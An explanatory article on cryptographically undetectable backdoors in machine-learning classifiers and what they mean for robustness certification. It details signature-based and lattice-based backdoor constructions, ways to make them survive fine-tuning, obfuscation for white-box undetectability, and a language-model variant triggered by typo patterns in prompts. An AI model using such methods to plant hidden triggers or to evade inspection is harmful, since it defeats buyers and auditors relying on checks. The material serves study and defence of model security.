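# What Undetectable Backdoors Imply for Certifying Adversarial Robustness

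## Adversarial examples, backdoors and two ways to check robustness

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret change the model's output at will. In 2022 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that broad classes of inspection cannot detect. They saw this as an obstacle to related research that tries to certify that a model withstands small malicious changes to its input.

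In one example, a bank pays an outside firm to build a classifier for deciding loan applications. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. In the version in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, the inputs are credit reports and income histories, and the categories are "approve" and "deny". The firm is the trainer and may be malicious. The bank is the buyer, which receives the finished model and must decide whether to trust it.

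The bank can easily check accuracy by holding back 2,000 past applications whose right answers it knows, running the classifier on them and counting the mistakes. If the true accuracy is 95%, the measured figure will usually be within a percentage point of it. But accuracy is an average, and *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, 2026) points out that a model can score well overall and still do badly on the particular inputs someone cares about. Suppose the classifier gives the wrong answer on one application in a billion because of a fault. A random sample of 2,000 will miss the fault about 99.9998% of the time, but a person who knows which applications trigger it can submit one every day. The cryptographer Yuval Ishai described this danger to Quanta Magazine, saying that the trainer could tell friends how to adjust their data slightly to get favourable treatment.

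### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated small limit, in a way that changes the classifier's output. On images, the change may be too small for a person to notice. Researchers knew of the problem in spam filters by 2004. In 2013, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks. They used the model's gradients, which show how to adjust each number in the input to change the output fastest. Attackers who cannot see inside the model can also produce adversarial examples, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries.

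Researchers commonly use three measures of how small a change is. For example, an application coded as the four numbers (52, 20, 7, 41) might be changed to (52, 23, 3, 41), which raises the second number by 3 and lowers the third by 4.

- The number of coordinates changed, written ℓ0, is 2.
- The largest change to any coordinate, written ℓ∞, is 4.
- The Euclidean length of the change, written ℓ2, is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

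These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of tiny colour photographs, represents each picture as 3,072 brightness values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255, a common limit in robustness research, leaves the picture looking almost the same. The largest change is only about 0.03, but all 3,072 coordinates change and the Euclidean length is about 1.74. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 changes only one coordinate and has a Euclidean length of 1, but the largest change is as big as the scale allows. A robustness claim therefore means little unless it specifies both a distance measure and a size. For example, a guarantee against all changes of Euclidean length up to 0.5 would cover neither of these changes.

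### Attacking a model and proving it safe

Robustness claims usually rest on empirical tests. A tester runs the best available search for adversarial examples within the chosen limit on a set of inputs, and reports how often the classifier still gives the right answer. Many researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust image classifiers with ordinary ones. One of the stronger results it lists is for a CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack at the 8/255 limit.

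A failed search is weak evidence, however, because a better search may succeed. NIST describes many defences that held up against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. One group of researchers circumvented 13 published defences, and another bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The standard tool, AutoAttack, also gives testers no way to check how close its result comes to the best that all known attacks could achieve together, according to *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026).

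The alternative is to prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of an input. A certifier is an algorithm that takes a model and an input and either guarantees this or abstains. The distance the guarantee covers is the certified radius.

For a very simple model, the proof takes one line. Suppose the bank's classifier computes the score 3a + 4b − 20 from two numbers in the application and approves whenever the score is positive. An applicant with a = 6 and b = 3 scores 10. A change of Euclidean length r can lower the score by at most 5r, since √(3² + 4²) = 5, so no change shorter than 2 can turn this approval into a denial, however clever the attacker is. Deep networks have no such formula. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that deciding exactly whether a change of a given size can alter the decision is NP-complete for a common type of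 network, which in practice rules out exact answers for large ones. Practical certifiers therefore use cautious bounds and issue no certificate when the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

A certifier is sound if it never gives a false guarantee. A sound certifier may still decline to certify robust inputs, and one that always declined would be sound but useless. Designers can also make a certifier unsound by accident. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which uses a program verifier to check a certifier, identifies soundness faults in the design and code of earlier certifiers.

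Researchers score a whole model by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the certifier certifies at a given distance. For any one network, this share cannot exceed the accuracy that remains under attack, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), because no sound certifier can certify an input that an attack has broken. If a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right, an attack breaks 200 of those and a sound certifier certifies another 500, the number that are truly robust is between 500 and 700.

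Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. A network may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, and a simple linear model may have exact certificates that all cover only tiny input changes. A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. If the bank's classifier wrongly denies an applicant, the certificate guarantees only that it will deny every similar application too.

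A certificate, unlike a failed attack, gives the bank a guarantee that does not depend on what the attacker knows. An attack-based figure measures how the model fares against people with the tester's methods and information, but a trainer may have a good deal more of both.

### What a backdoor adds

Ordinary adversarial examples arise without anyone planting them, and anyone with enough skill can look for them. With a backdoor, the model's trainer plants the weakness deliberately and keeps a backdoor key, a secret that lets its holder turn any input into a nearby one with a different output. Formally, a backdoor consists of two efficient procedures. The first trains a model and returns it with a key. The second takes an input and the key and returns an altered input within a fixed distance of the original. The trainer can use the key, sell it or give it away.

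A good training algorithm therefore does not protect the buyer by itself. Even if the bank insisted on an algorithm because it provably leaves no adversarial examples, the trainer can run a different one and deliver a model that looks the same. We call a model honest if the agreed algorithm produced it, and backdoored if the malicious version did.

The holder of a backdoor key is not necessarily the only one who can find strong adversarial examples. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that the 2022 work did not analyse whether an outsider could find adversarial examples as strong as those the key provides. It reports that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider can efficiently find stronger ones. A claim that a backdoor gives its owner exclusive control therefore needs its own proof, separate from the proof that the backdoor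 is undetectable.

The word "backdoor" also has an older use. In 2017 researchers added a small patch to some of the pictures in a training set and changed their labels. The network learned to associate the patch with the false label, and afterwards misclassified any picture that carried it. Most published backdoor attacks use this method, called data poisoning, which leaves the defender in a better position than the 2022 backdoors do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when the secret reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned data, a defender with as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger condition. The defender can do this by rerunning the attacker's training, which taught a model to recognise the trigger from such examples. The proof does not extend to the 2022 backdoors, which enter through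 the randomness of training or through the weights, the numbers that training sets.

### The cryptographic vocabulary

An inspector with unlimited time could try every possible key, so any claim about what no inspector can do must limit the inspector's time. Cryptographers set this limit using a number n, the security parameter, which governs the length of the keys. An efficient algorithm may make random choices, but its running time must grow no faster than some fixed power of n. At n = 256, an algorithm that takes n³ steps takes about 17 million, which a laptop can run almost instantly, while one that tries all 2ⁿ keys must try about 10⁷⁷.

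A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below one divided by any fixed power of n as n grows. For example, the chance of guessing a random n-bit key in one try is 1/2ⁿ, which is negligible. Even many guesses are unlikely to succeed when n is large. A billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would total fewer than 10²⁷, which is a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ possible keys for large n.

Computational indistinguishability combines the two ideas. Imagine that someone tosses a coin, hands an inspector either an honest or a backdoored model accordingly, and asks which it is. The two kinds are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient inspector is right with probability at most one half plus a negligible amount. In symbols, for every efficient algorithm A that answers 0 or 1, the difference

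|Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible. The definition covers every efficient test, including those that nobody has invented yet. It does not require the two kinds of model to be alike. They may differ enormously, so long as the difference is too hard to find.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A printed telephone directory is a rough analogy, because you can look up a person's number in seconds but may have to read the whole book to find whose number you have. Cryptographers want functions that no efficient algorithm can reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but almost all of cryptography assumes they do.

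The last of these tools is the digital signature. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. The signer can use the signing key to produce a signature, which is a string of bits, for any message, and anyone with the verification key can check that the signature matches the message. Forgery must remain infeasible even for someone who has seen valid signatures on many messages of their own choosing. In 1988 Goldwasser and two colleagues devised the first scheme rigorously proven to meet this requirement, and such schemes can be built from any one-way function. Signatures are useful for backdoors because a program can contain everything needed to recognise a valid signature without containing anything that helps to make one.

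### What the 2022 result covers

If one-way functions exist, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that no efficient algorithm can detect just by querying the model. For certain training algorithms, and under more specific assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, a trainer can add a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect even with access to all the model's weights.

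Only the first sentence applies to "any classifier", which includes models for text, images or tables of figures, provided the input has room to carry a signature. The buyer in this case is a bank with no experts of its own. It supplies data, leaves the design to the trainer and tests the finished model by running it on inputs. A backdoor that such testing cannot feasibly reveal is called black-box undetectable. This guarantee doesn't cover a buyer who inspects the model's internals. In the simplest version, the signature-checking code sits beside the original network, where a competent auditor could well notice it.

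The second sentence concerns a more demanding customer, a bank that knows exactly which network and training procedure it wants, lacks only the computing power, and examines what comes back. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if this examination can't reveal it. The 2022 proofs are much more limited for this kind of backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues note that both constructions are limited to networks with one hidden layer, a single layer of artificial neurons between input and output. The trainer hides the key in first-layer weights that are supposed to be random and that training never adjusts. Modern deep networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which might erase the hidden pattern.

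In both cases, "undetectable" is relative to a particular honest training algorithm and to inspectors with realistic computing power. NIST describes the 2022 backdoors as "information-theoretically undetectable", which would mean that even unlimited computation could not detect them, but the proofs rule out detection only with realistic computing power. An inspector with unlimited time could detect the first kind by querying the model on every possible input until one contained a valid signature, and the second kind by searching the weights for the hidden pattern.

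## A backdoor that can be added to any classifier

The backdoor that works on any classifier leaves the original model unchanged and adds a component that checks each input for a hidden digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the construction in two steps, first using a simple checksum and then replacing it with a signature.

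### The formal definition

Goldwasser and colleagues call the honest training algorithm Train and the backdoor's two procedures Backdoor and Activate. For a classifier with two possible outputs, 1 and −1, the procedures work as follows.

- Backdoor takes training data and the security parameter n, and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ such that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

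The bound γ and the distance measure are fixed in advance. We call x′ a triggered input. In a variant for models that output a score between −1 and 1, the key holder can choose which end of the scale the score should land on.

Secrecy requires a separate condition, because these two do not guarantee it. Let h be a model from Train and h̃ a model from Backdoor. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for any data, h and h̃ are computationally indistinguishable to algorithms that can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot see inside the model.

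This condition also requires the backdoored model to be accurate. Measuring accuracy on a test set is one such efficient algorithm, so if Train reliably produces models with 95% accuracy, Backdoor must too. Triggered inputs must therefore be so rare in ordinary data that no test set of feasible size is likely to contain one.

### A first version with a checksum

Suppose each input is a list of d positive and negative numbers. The trainer divides the d coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string v of n random bits, one for each group. The parity of a group is 1 if an odd number of its coordinates are non-negative, and 0 otherwise. An input passes the checksum if every group's parity matches its bit in v.

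The backdoored network computes the original network's answer and the checksum in parallel. If the input fails the checksum, the network outputs the original answer. If the input passes, the network instead outputs the sign of one coordinate, which the trainer chose beforehand.

For any fixed input, each parity matches a random bit with probability 1/2, so the input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 100, that is less than one in 10³⁰. Because the trainer chooses v at random, this holds for any input the buyer picks without knowing v, including one drawn at random from test data.

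The trainer, who knows v, can make any input pass. For example, suppose n = 4, the parities of an application are 1, 0, 0, 1, and v is 1, 1, 0, 0. The trainer can fix both mismatches by changing the sign of one coordinate in the second group and one in the fourth. In general, satisfying the checksum takes at most n sign changes and setting the output takes one more, so the trainer needs to change at most n + 1 coordinates.

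This is already enough to hide the backdoor from a buyer who can only query the model. A buyer who makes q queries has at most a q/2ⁿ chance of hitting a triggered input, and that bound does not rely on unproven assumptions about computational hardness.

But other people can copy the backdoor. Anyone can find v by reading the network. A customer who knows the grouping and buys a single triggered input can compute its parities, which are the bits of v, and then trigger the backdoor on any input. Even without the grouping, a large enough collection of triggered inputs reveals the secret, because each parity condition is a linear equation and enough solutions determine the equations.

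### Replacing the checksum with a signature

The second version splits the input into three parts, x = (w, y, σ). Here w is the ordinary content, y is a single bit and σ is a slot of n bits, long enough to hold a signature. The trainer generates a signing key and a verification key, and puts only the verification key in the model. The backdoored model is then

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

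The signing key is the backdoor key. To trigger the backdoor, the key's holder sets y to 0 for an output of 1, or to 1 for an output of −1, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into the slot. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input and does not change w.

Nobody without the signing key can efficiently find a triggered input. The models h and h̃ can disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose someone had an efficient method for finding such an input, even one that needed all of the weights. Since h̃ does not contain the signing key, a forger who knew only the verification key could build h̃ by attaching the signature check to h. The forger could then run the method on h̃ and read a valid signature off the input it returned. Since the signature scheme is secure, no such method exists.

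Black-box undetectability follows because an inspector who never finds an input on which the models disagree sees only the answers that h would have given. The backdoor also preserves accuracy for the same reason. If the models disagreed on ordinary data at any noticeable rate, someone could forge signatures by drawing random examples. The construction assumes only that secure signature schemes exist.

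The proof guarantees that the triggered inputs stay hidden, but anyone who reads the network may notice the signature-checking component. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), lecture notes from a course that Vaikuntanathan taught at MIT, gives this as the reason the construction is not white-box undetectable. A buyer who notices the component learns that the model has a backdoor and could remove the component, but still cannot produce a triggered input.

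Goldwasser and colleagues also looked for less conspicuous versions of the backdoor. They show that a four-layer neural network can perform the verification step of certain signature schemes, so adding this component to a ten-layer network does not make it deeper. They expect the component to look more like part of a trained network, but they have not proved that an inspector would miss it.

### An example with small pictures

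For example, a classifier might sort CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and vehicles. The files store each picture's 3,072 values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which the classifier divides by 255. Flipping the last binary digit of a stored value, its least significant bit, changes the value by 1, or by 1/255 after the division.

The trainer reserves the last bits of 513 values, 512 of them for a signature and one for the target bit that selects "animal" or "vehicle". The whole picture takes up 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits, so the signature covers the other 24,064, including the target bit. Triggering the backdoor then has these effects:

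- At most 513 of the 3,072 values change. About half the reserved bits will already be right by chance, so the typical number is nearer 257.
- No value moves by more than 1/255, or about 0.004.
- The Euclidean length of the change is at most √513/255, or about 0.089.

The largest change is an eighth of the common 8/255 limit, and the Euclidean length is about a twentieth of the 1.74 produced by shifting every value by 8/255. Every picture has an adversarial example this close, so no sound certifier can certify any picture at a Euclidean distance of 0.089 or more. An attacker without the key, however, has no feedback to guide a step-by-step search, because a forged signature with one wrong bit fails as completely as a string of random bits.

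The backdoor in this example is also fragile, because a buyer could destroy the signature by randomizing the last bit of every value before classifying the picture. Choi and Wu describe this remedy for the general construction, though it requires the buyer to know which part of the input carries the signature.

Ordinary classifiers also have errors near most inputs, but the general argument for this guarantees an error only within a larger distance than a backdoor needs. Choi and Wu consider inputs of d independent random bits and a classifier that is wrong on a small fixed share of inputs. A theorem in probability then implies that almost every input is within a modest multiple of √d bit flips of an error. With a million bits and an error rate of 1%, their bound puts at least 99% of inputs within about 3,035 flips of an error. A backdoor with a 512-bit signature needs at most 513 flips for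 any input of any length. Real data are not independent random bits, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how little the key holder has to change.

### Why customers cannot copy the backdoor

The trainer in the bank example might keep the key and sell triggered loan applications one at a time. Customers could then pool their purchases and try to work out how to make more. A backdoor is non-replicable if the pooled applications don't help them do so.

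The formal definition compares two attackers. Both have the backdoored model and try to produce a pair of nearby inputs that it classifies differently, but one can also ask the trainer for triggered versions of as many inputs as it likes. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker with this extra access, some efficient attacker without it succeeds with at most a negligibly lower probability.

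The definition bars the first attacker from using a purchased input as the altered member of its pair. Otherwise the attacker could take a purchased input that contains the trigger, change an unimportant bit so that the signature no longer matched, and present the two inputs as a new discovery.

The signature version meets this definition because each signature covers the rest of the input, so a signature from one application is not valid on another. In the proof, an attacker who has bought no triggered inputs generates a fresh pair of keys and puts the new verification key into the model. This attacker can now sign anything, and so can supply triggered inputs to a second attacker, as the trainer would. Any new pair of inputs the second attacker returns cannot rely on a fresh valid signature, since that would be a forgery. It must exploit an ordinary weakness of the underlying classifier,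 so it also works on the original model.

Choi and Wu state a stronger version of non-replicability, under which nobody without the key can feasibly find any adversarial example in the backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid that wording because ordinary classifiers also have adversarial examples, which outsiders can often find. Non-replicability therefore doesn't make the trainer the only one who can fool a typical image network. If the honest training algorithm leaves no adversarial examples, however, every input to the backdoored model has one, and only the key holder can feasibly find any.

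### An implementation on image classifiers

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a version of the signature backdoor for photographs. They ran a separate signature checker alongside ResNet-18, a standard image network, and hid the signatures in the least significant bits of the pictures. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in many more categories.

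They used two signature schemes. Ed25519 produces signatures of 512 bits, as in the example above. Dilithium2, which is meant to resist quantum computers, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, or about 19,000 bits. A signature that long does not fit in the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so they tried Dilithium2 only on ImageNet, where both schemes gave the same accuracy.

| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
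|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, unaltered pictures | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, signature in the wrong place | 92.29% | 80.11% |
| Backdoored model, valid signature | 0.80% | 1.03% |

A valid signature destroys the classifier's accuracy, but the backdoor stays inactive if the signature is misplaced by even one pixel. The main drawback is that extracting the message and signature from the picture slows classification. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, ResNet-18 took up to 25.8 times as long as usual. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues suggest that parallel processing could reduce it. The definition of black-box undetectability concerns only the model's outputs, so a buyer who timed the responses might notice the delay, which the proof does not cover.

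The implementation also differs from the 2022 construction in that it signs only a short text chosen by the attacker and the picture's correct label, both hidden in the picture. Anyone who obtained one triggered picture could copy the hidden bits into the same positions in another picture, and the checker would accept them. Ngo and colleagues restate the non-replicability theorem, but its proof depends on signing the rest of the input, so it does not apply to the system they tested.

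### Whether further training removes the backdoor

A buyer might try to disable a backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training the delivered model a little further on the buyer's own data. Fine-tuning usually uses gradient descent, which measures the model's errors with a number called the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. To choose the adjustments, it calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight alone changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, and if they are all zero, the weights stay the same.

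Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can give any network this property without altering what it computes. The trainer combines three copies of the network and outputs their majority vote. Changing a weight in one copy can affect only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. The vote outputs 1 when the three answers, each 0 or 1, add up to at least 3/2. Since the copies always agree, the sum is either 0 or 3, so small changes to the threshold or to the weight of any one vote don't affect the output. Every entry in the gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the network and its backdoor unchanged. The new network is one layer deeper and roughly three times as large.

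This persistence theorem applies to less of real fine-tuning than it first appears to. The proof only handles changes to one weight at a time and relies on units that output exactly 0 or 1, so it does not cover a buyer who adds noise to all the weights at once or deletes some of them. It also does not cover weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights directly and so has its own gradient. A buyer who fine-tunes a model and finds that none of the weights have changed has good reason to be suspicious. Black-box undetectability does not protect the trainer here, because this buyer is looking at the weights.

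A more practical threat, a backdoor that survives the buyer's fine-tuning, does not require the triple copy. The buyer's data will contain no valid signatures, so the signature check returns "invalid" on every example during fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues argue informally that, in most natural versions of the construction, the gradient for the checking component is then zero. Fine-tuning can therefore update the original classifier while leaving the backdoor intact. In the system that Ngo and colleagues built, the checker is separate from the network's weights, so fine-tuning the network cannot affect it.

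### Hiding the mechanism by obfuscation

A trainer who expects the buyer to read the network could try to obfuscate all of it, rewriting it so that it behaves as before but its workings are hard to understand. One form of obfuscation, called indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that if two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under natural cryptographic assumptions.

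The guarantee does not apply directly to backdoors, because honest and backdoored models give different outputs on triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues thought it was too weak to provide white-box undetectability. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues found a way around this in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), for trainers who obfuscate every model they deliver, including honest ones. The honest trainer converts the finished network into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The malicious trainer does the same but inserts a backdoor before the obfuscation.

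Besides the signature, this backdoor has a second condition, which uses a pseudorandom generator. This is an algorithm that expands a short random string, called a seed, into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. The model stores a target string, and the backdoor responds only if the input contains a seed that expands into the target. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable compares three obfuscated models.

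1. The honest model has no backdoor.
2. The intermediate model contains the backdoor code, but its target string is truly random. If seeds have 128 bits and targets have 256, at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible targets have a matching seed. Almost certainly no seed matches, so the backdoor can never respond and the model behaves exactly like the honest one. The obfuscation guarantee then makes the two indistinguishable.
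3. The backdoored model has a target string that the trainer made from a secret seed. It differs from the intermediate model only in that string, and anyone who could tell them apart could tell the generator's output from random bits.

So no efficient inspector can distinguish the first model from the third, even with access to every weight. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, and the trainer can make the required change to each coordinate as small as desired. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models by hiding the seed in the wording of a prompt, for instance in a pattern of deliberate typos. This version is also white-box undetectable, but they leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

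An obvious objection is that honest models aren't normally obfuscated. The theorem compares two obfuscated networks, and a network straight from training resembles neither. Goldwasser and colleagues raised the same objection in 2022 to an earlier construction by Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon, which also relied on obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues answer that honest firms have good reasons to obfuscate their models, since it would protect their designs from competitors and make private training data harder to extract. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code.

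However, machine code is a much weaker disguise than the theorem requires, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". They leave open whether the obfuscation methods that firms can use today would hide a backdoor. A buyer who has specified the architecture and training procedure can also refuse an obfuscated network, so to deceive that buyer the trainer must hide the backdoor in a network that looks ordinary.

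## Backdoors hidden in random weights

Some training algorithms start by drawing random numbers that become permanent weights in the model. A malicious trainer can replace them with numbers that look just as random but share a secret pattern, then follow the rest of the algorithm faithfully. Goldwasser and colleagues use this idea to build a backdoor designed to stay hidden from a buyer who specifies the training algorithm and reads every weight.

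### What white-box undetectability means

The definition of white-box undetectability is the same as the black-box one, except that the inspecting algorithms receive a complete description of the model. For a neural network, the description lists every weight and every connection between neurons. An algorithm with this description can also run the network on any input, so a white-box undetectable backdoor is also black-box undetectable.

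### The honest algorithm

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a less computationally demanding substitute for kernel methods, which classify inputs by measuring how similar they are to one another. A random Fourier features network takes an input x of d numbers and has one hidden layer of m neurons. Training has three steps.

1. For each neuron, draw a weight vector g of d independent numbers from the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Also draw a phase b, a random number between 0 and 1.
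2. Set the neuron's output, called a feature, to φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)). The inner product ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results.
3. Use the labelled data to train one output weight per neuron. The network computes the weighted sum of the features, which is its score, and outputs the score's sign.

Only the third step uses the data, and it works with any method for training a linear classifier. The first-layer weights stay as they were drawn.

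### Weights that share a secret

The malicious trainer changes only the first step. The trainer picks a secret vector s, the backdoor key, and draws every weight vector g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is almost exactly a half-integer, such as −1.5, 0.5 or 7.5. To trigger the backdoor on an input x, the key holder submits x + s.

If ⟨g, s⟩ = k + ½ for some whole number k, the new feature is

cos(2π(⟨g, x + s⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2πk + π) = −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

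The 2πk term is a whole number of full turns, so it doesn't change the cosine, and the remaining π is a half turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. This happens in every neuron, so the score also changes sign, whatever the output weights are.

For example, take the key s = (1, 0, 2), the input x = (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) and a network with two neurons.

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Weights g | (0.7, −1.2, 0.4) | (−0.3, 0.9, 0.4) |
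| Phase b | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ⟨g, s⟩ | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature for x | 0.588 | −0.309 |
| Feature for x + s | −0.588 | 0.309 |

With output weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the score goes from about 0.285 to −0.285.

The trainer does not need to influence the output weights, so the third step can use the buyer's own data and even a method designed to produce certifiably robust linear classifiers. If the buyer demanded proof that the trainer had run exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the trainer could provide it, unless the proof also had to cover where the random numbers came from.

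The backdoored weight vectors lie close to a stack of parallel layers perpendicular to the key, which is why researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If the key has length L, the layers are 1/L apart. A key of length 0.5 would put most of the weight vectors on two layers, one standard deviation either side of the centre, which would be easy to detect. With a key of length 20, the layers are only a twentieth of a standard deviation apart, and they blur together when viewed from almost any direction except that of the key. A longer key makes the backdoor harder to detect, but it also makes a larger change to the input.

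### How much the key changes the input

To limit the change, the trainer puts the layered pattern in a small random subset of the coordinates. The other coordinates get ordinary random numbers, and the key is set to zero at them. By Theorem 6.3 of the 2022 paper, for any data distribution and any constant whole number c, triggering the backdoor changes at most d^(1/c) coordinates, and the change has Euclidean length 2d^(1/2c). The backdoor is white-box undetectable if certain lattice problems, described below, are hard for quantum computers.

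With 10,000 input coordinates, c = 2 gives a key that changes 100 coordinates and has length 20. Setting c = 4 reduces this to 10 coordinates and a length of about 6.3. The theorem allows any c because it describes what happens as d grows without limit. For a fixed d, though, a pattern in 10 coordinates is much easier to search for than one in 100.

The coordinates that do change, however few, change by a large amount. A vector of length 2√k spread over k coordinates has a typical entry of about 2, whatever k is. That is twice the range of a brightness value on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the signature backdoor in the earlier picture example changed no value by more than 1/255. The Fourier version therefore suits inputs whose coordinates vary more widely. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) notes that this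 version assumes the altered input is still a meaningful input for the model.

The theorem also assumes that the honest network's score is never too close to zero. The output weights must form a vector of length 1, and the score's absolute value on every valid input must be at least 1/m^c for some constant c. This assumption is necessary because the inner products are only approximately half-integers. If each is within d^(−p) of a half-integer, the errors in the m features can shift the score by an amount on the order of √m · d^(−p), and a score closer to zero than that might not change sign. The trainer can make p as large as necessary. If the assumption holds for only some inputs, the backdoor still works on those, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that standard searches for adversarial examples could handle the rest.

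Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Every triggered input is the original plus the same vector, so a loan applicant who buys one altered application can subtract the original from it and get the key. Collins and colleagues point out that reusing the vector is also a risk for the trainer. If the bank logs applications, the same change may turn up in many of them, even though inspecting the model would not reveal the backdoor.

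### Why a detector would solve hard lattice problems

A lattice is a regular grid of points, formed by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few basis vectors. The basis can hide simple facts about the grid. For example, the vectors (5, 2) and (7, 3) generate a lattice whose shortest step is (1, 0), which is three times the first vector minus twice the second. Finding short steps is easy in two dimensions, but the best known methods become infeasible in many hundreds of dimensions.

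The proof turns any detector of the backdoor into an algorithm for such problems.

1. Suppose someone receives m vectors and must decide whether they are ordinary Gaussian vectors or pancakes. They can use the vectors as first-layer weights, carry out the rest of the training and give the network to the detector. Ordinary vectors produce an honest network and pancakes produce a backdoored one, so the detector's verdict answers the question.
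2. Anyone who can recognise pancakes can solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. This problem supplies many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector and z lies between 0 and 1. Either z is purely random, or it is the fractional part of ⟨y, s⟩ plus a little noise, for a secret s. Keeping only the pairs with z close to ½ leaves ordinary Gaussian vectors in the first case and pancakes in the second.
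3. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient algorithm for Continuous Learning With Errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice. Their proof requires the secret to have length at least 2√k in k dimensions, which is where the length in Theorem 6.3 comes from.

The exact assumption is that at least one of two lattice problems has no efficient quantum algorithm. The first is to decide whether a lattice's shortest non-zero vector is shorter than a given length or longer than that length by a certain factor. The second is to find a full set of linearly independent lattice vectors whose lengths are all within a certain factor of the shortest possible. In both problems, the factor grows as a fixed power of the lattice's dimension.

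This is unusually strong support for a claim of undetectability. A detector that did noticeably better than guessing on randomly generated networks would lead to an algorithm that worked on every lattice, including the hardest. The argument also covers the spectral methods some backdoor detectors use, which look for directions in which data vary unusually. Collins and colleagues report that Neekon Vafa, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and a colleague later found a simpler argument based on ordinary Learning With Errors, a standard problem in cryptography. That argument can rest on the hardness of lattice problems for conventional computers.

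### Where the lattice assumption stands in December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of lattice results found by an internal Claude model. The main paper gives a new quantum algorithm for module lattices, whose algebraic structure makes cryptography more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that practical attacks had made essentially no use of this structure, but the new one uses it when the structured components are extremely large.

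A module lattice has k components, each of size n. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers whom Anthropic briefed in advance, gives the running time as roughly n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is some fixed power of k. For fixed k this is n^(O(log n)), which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. The running time also rises steeply with k. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), says the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on k.

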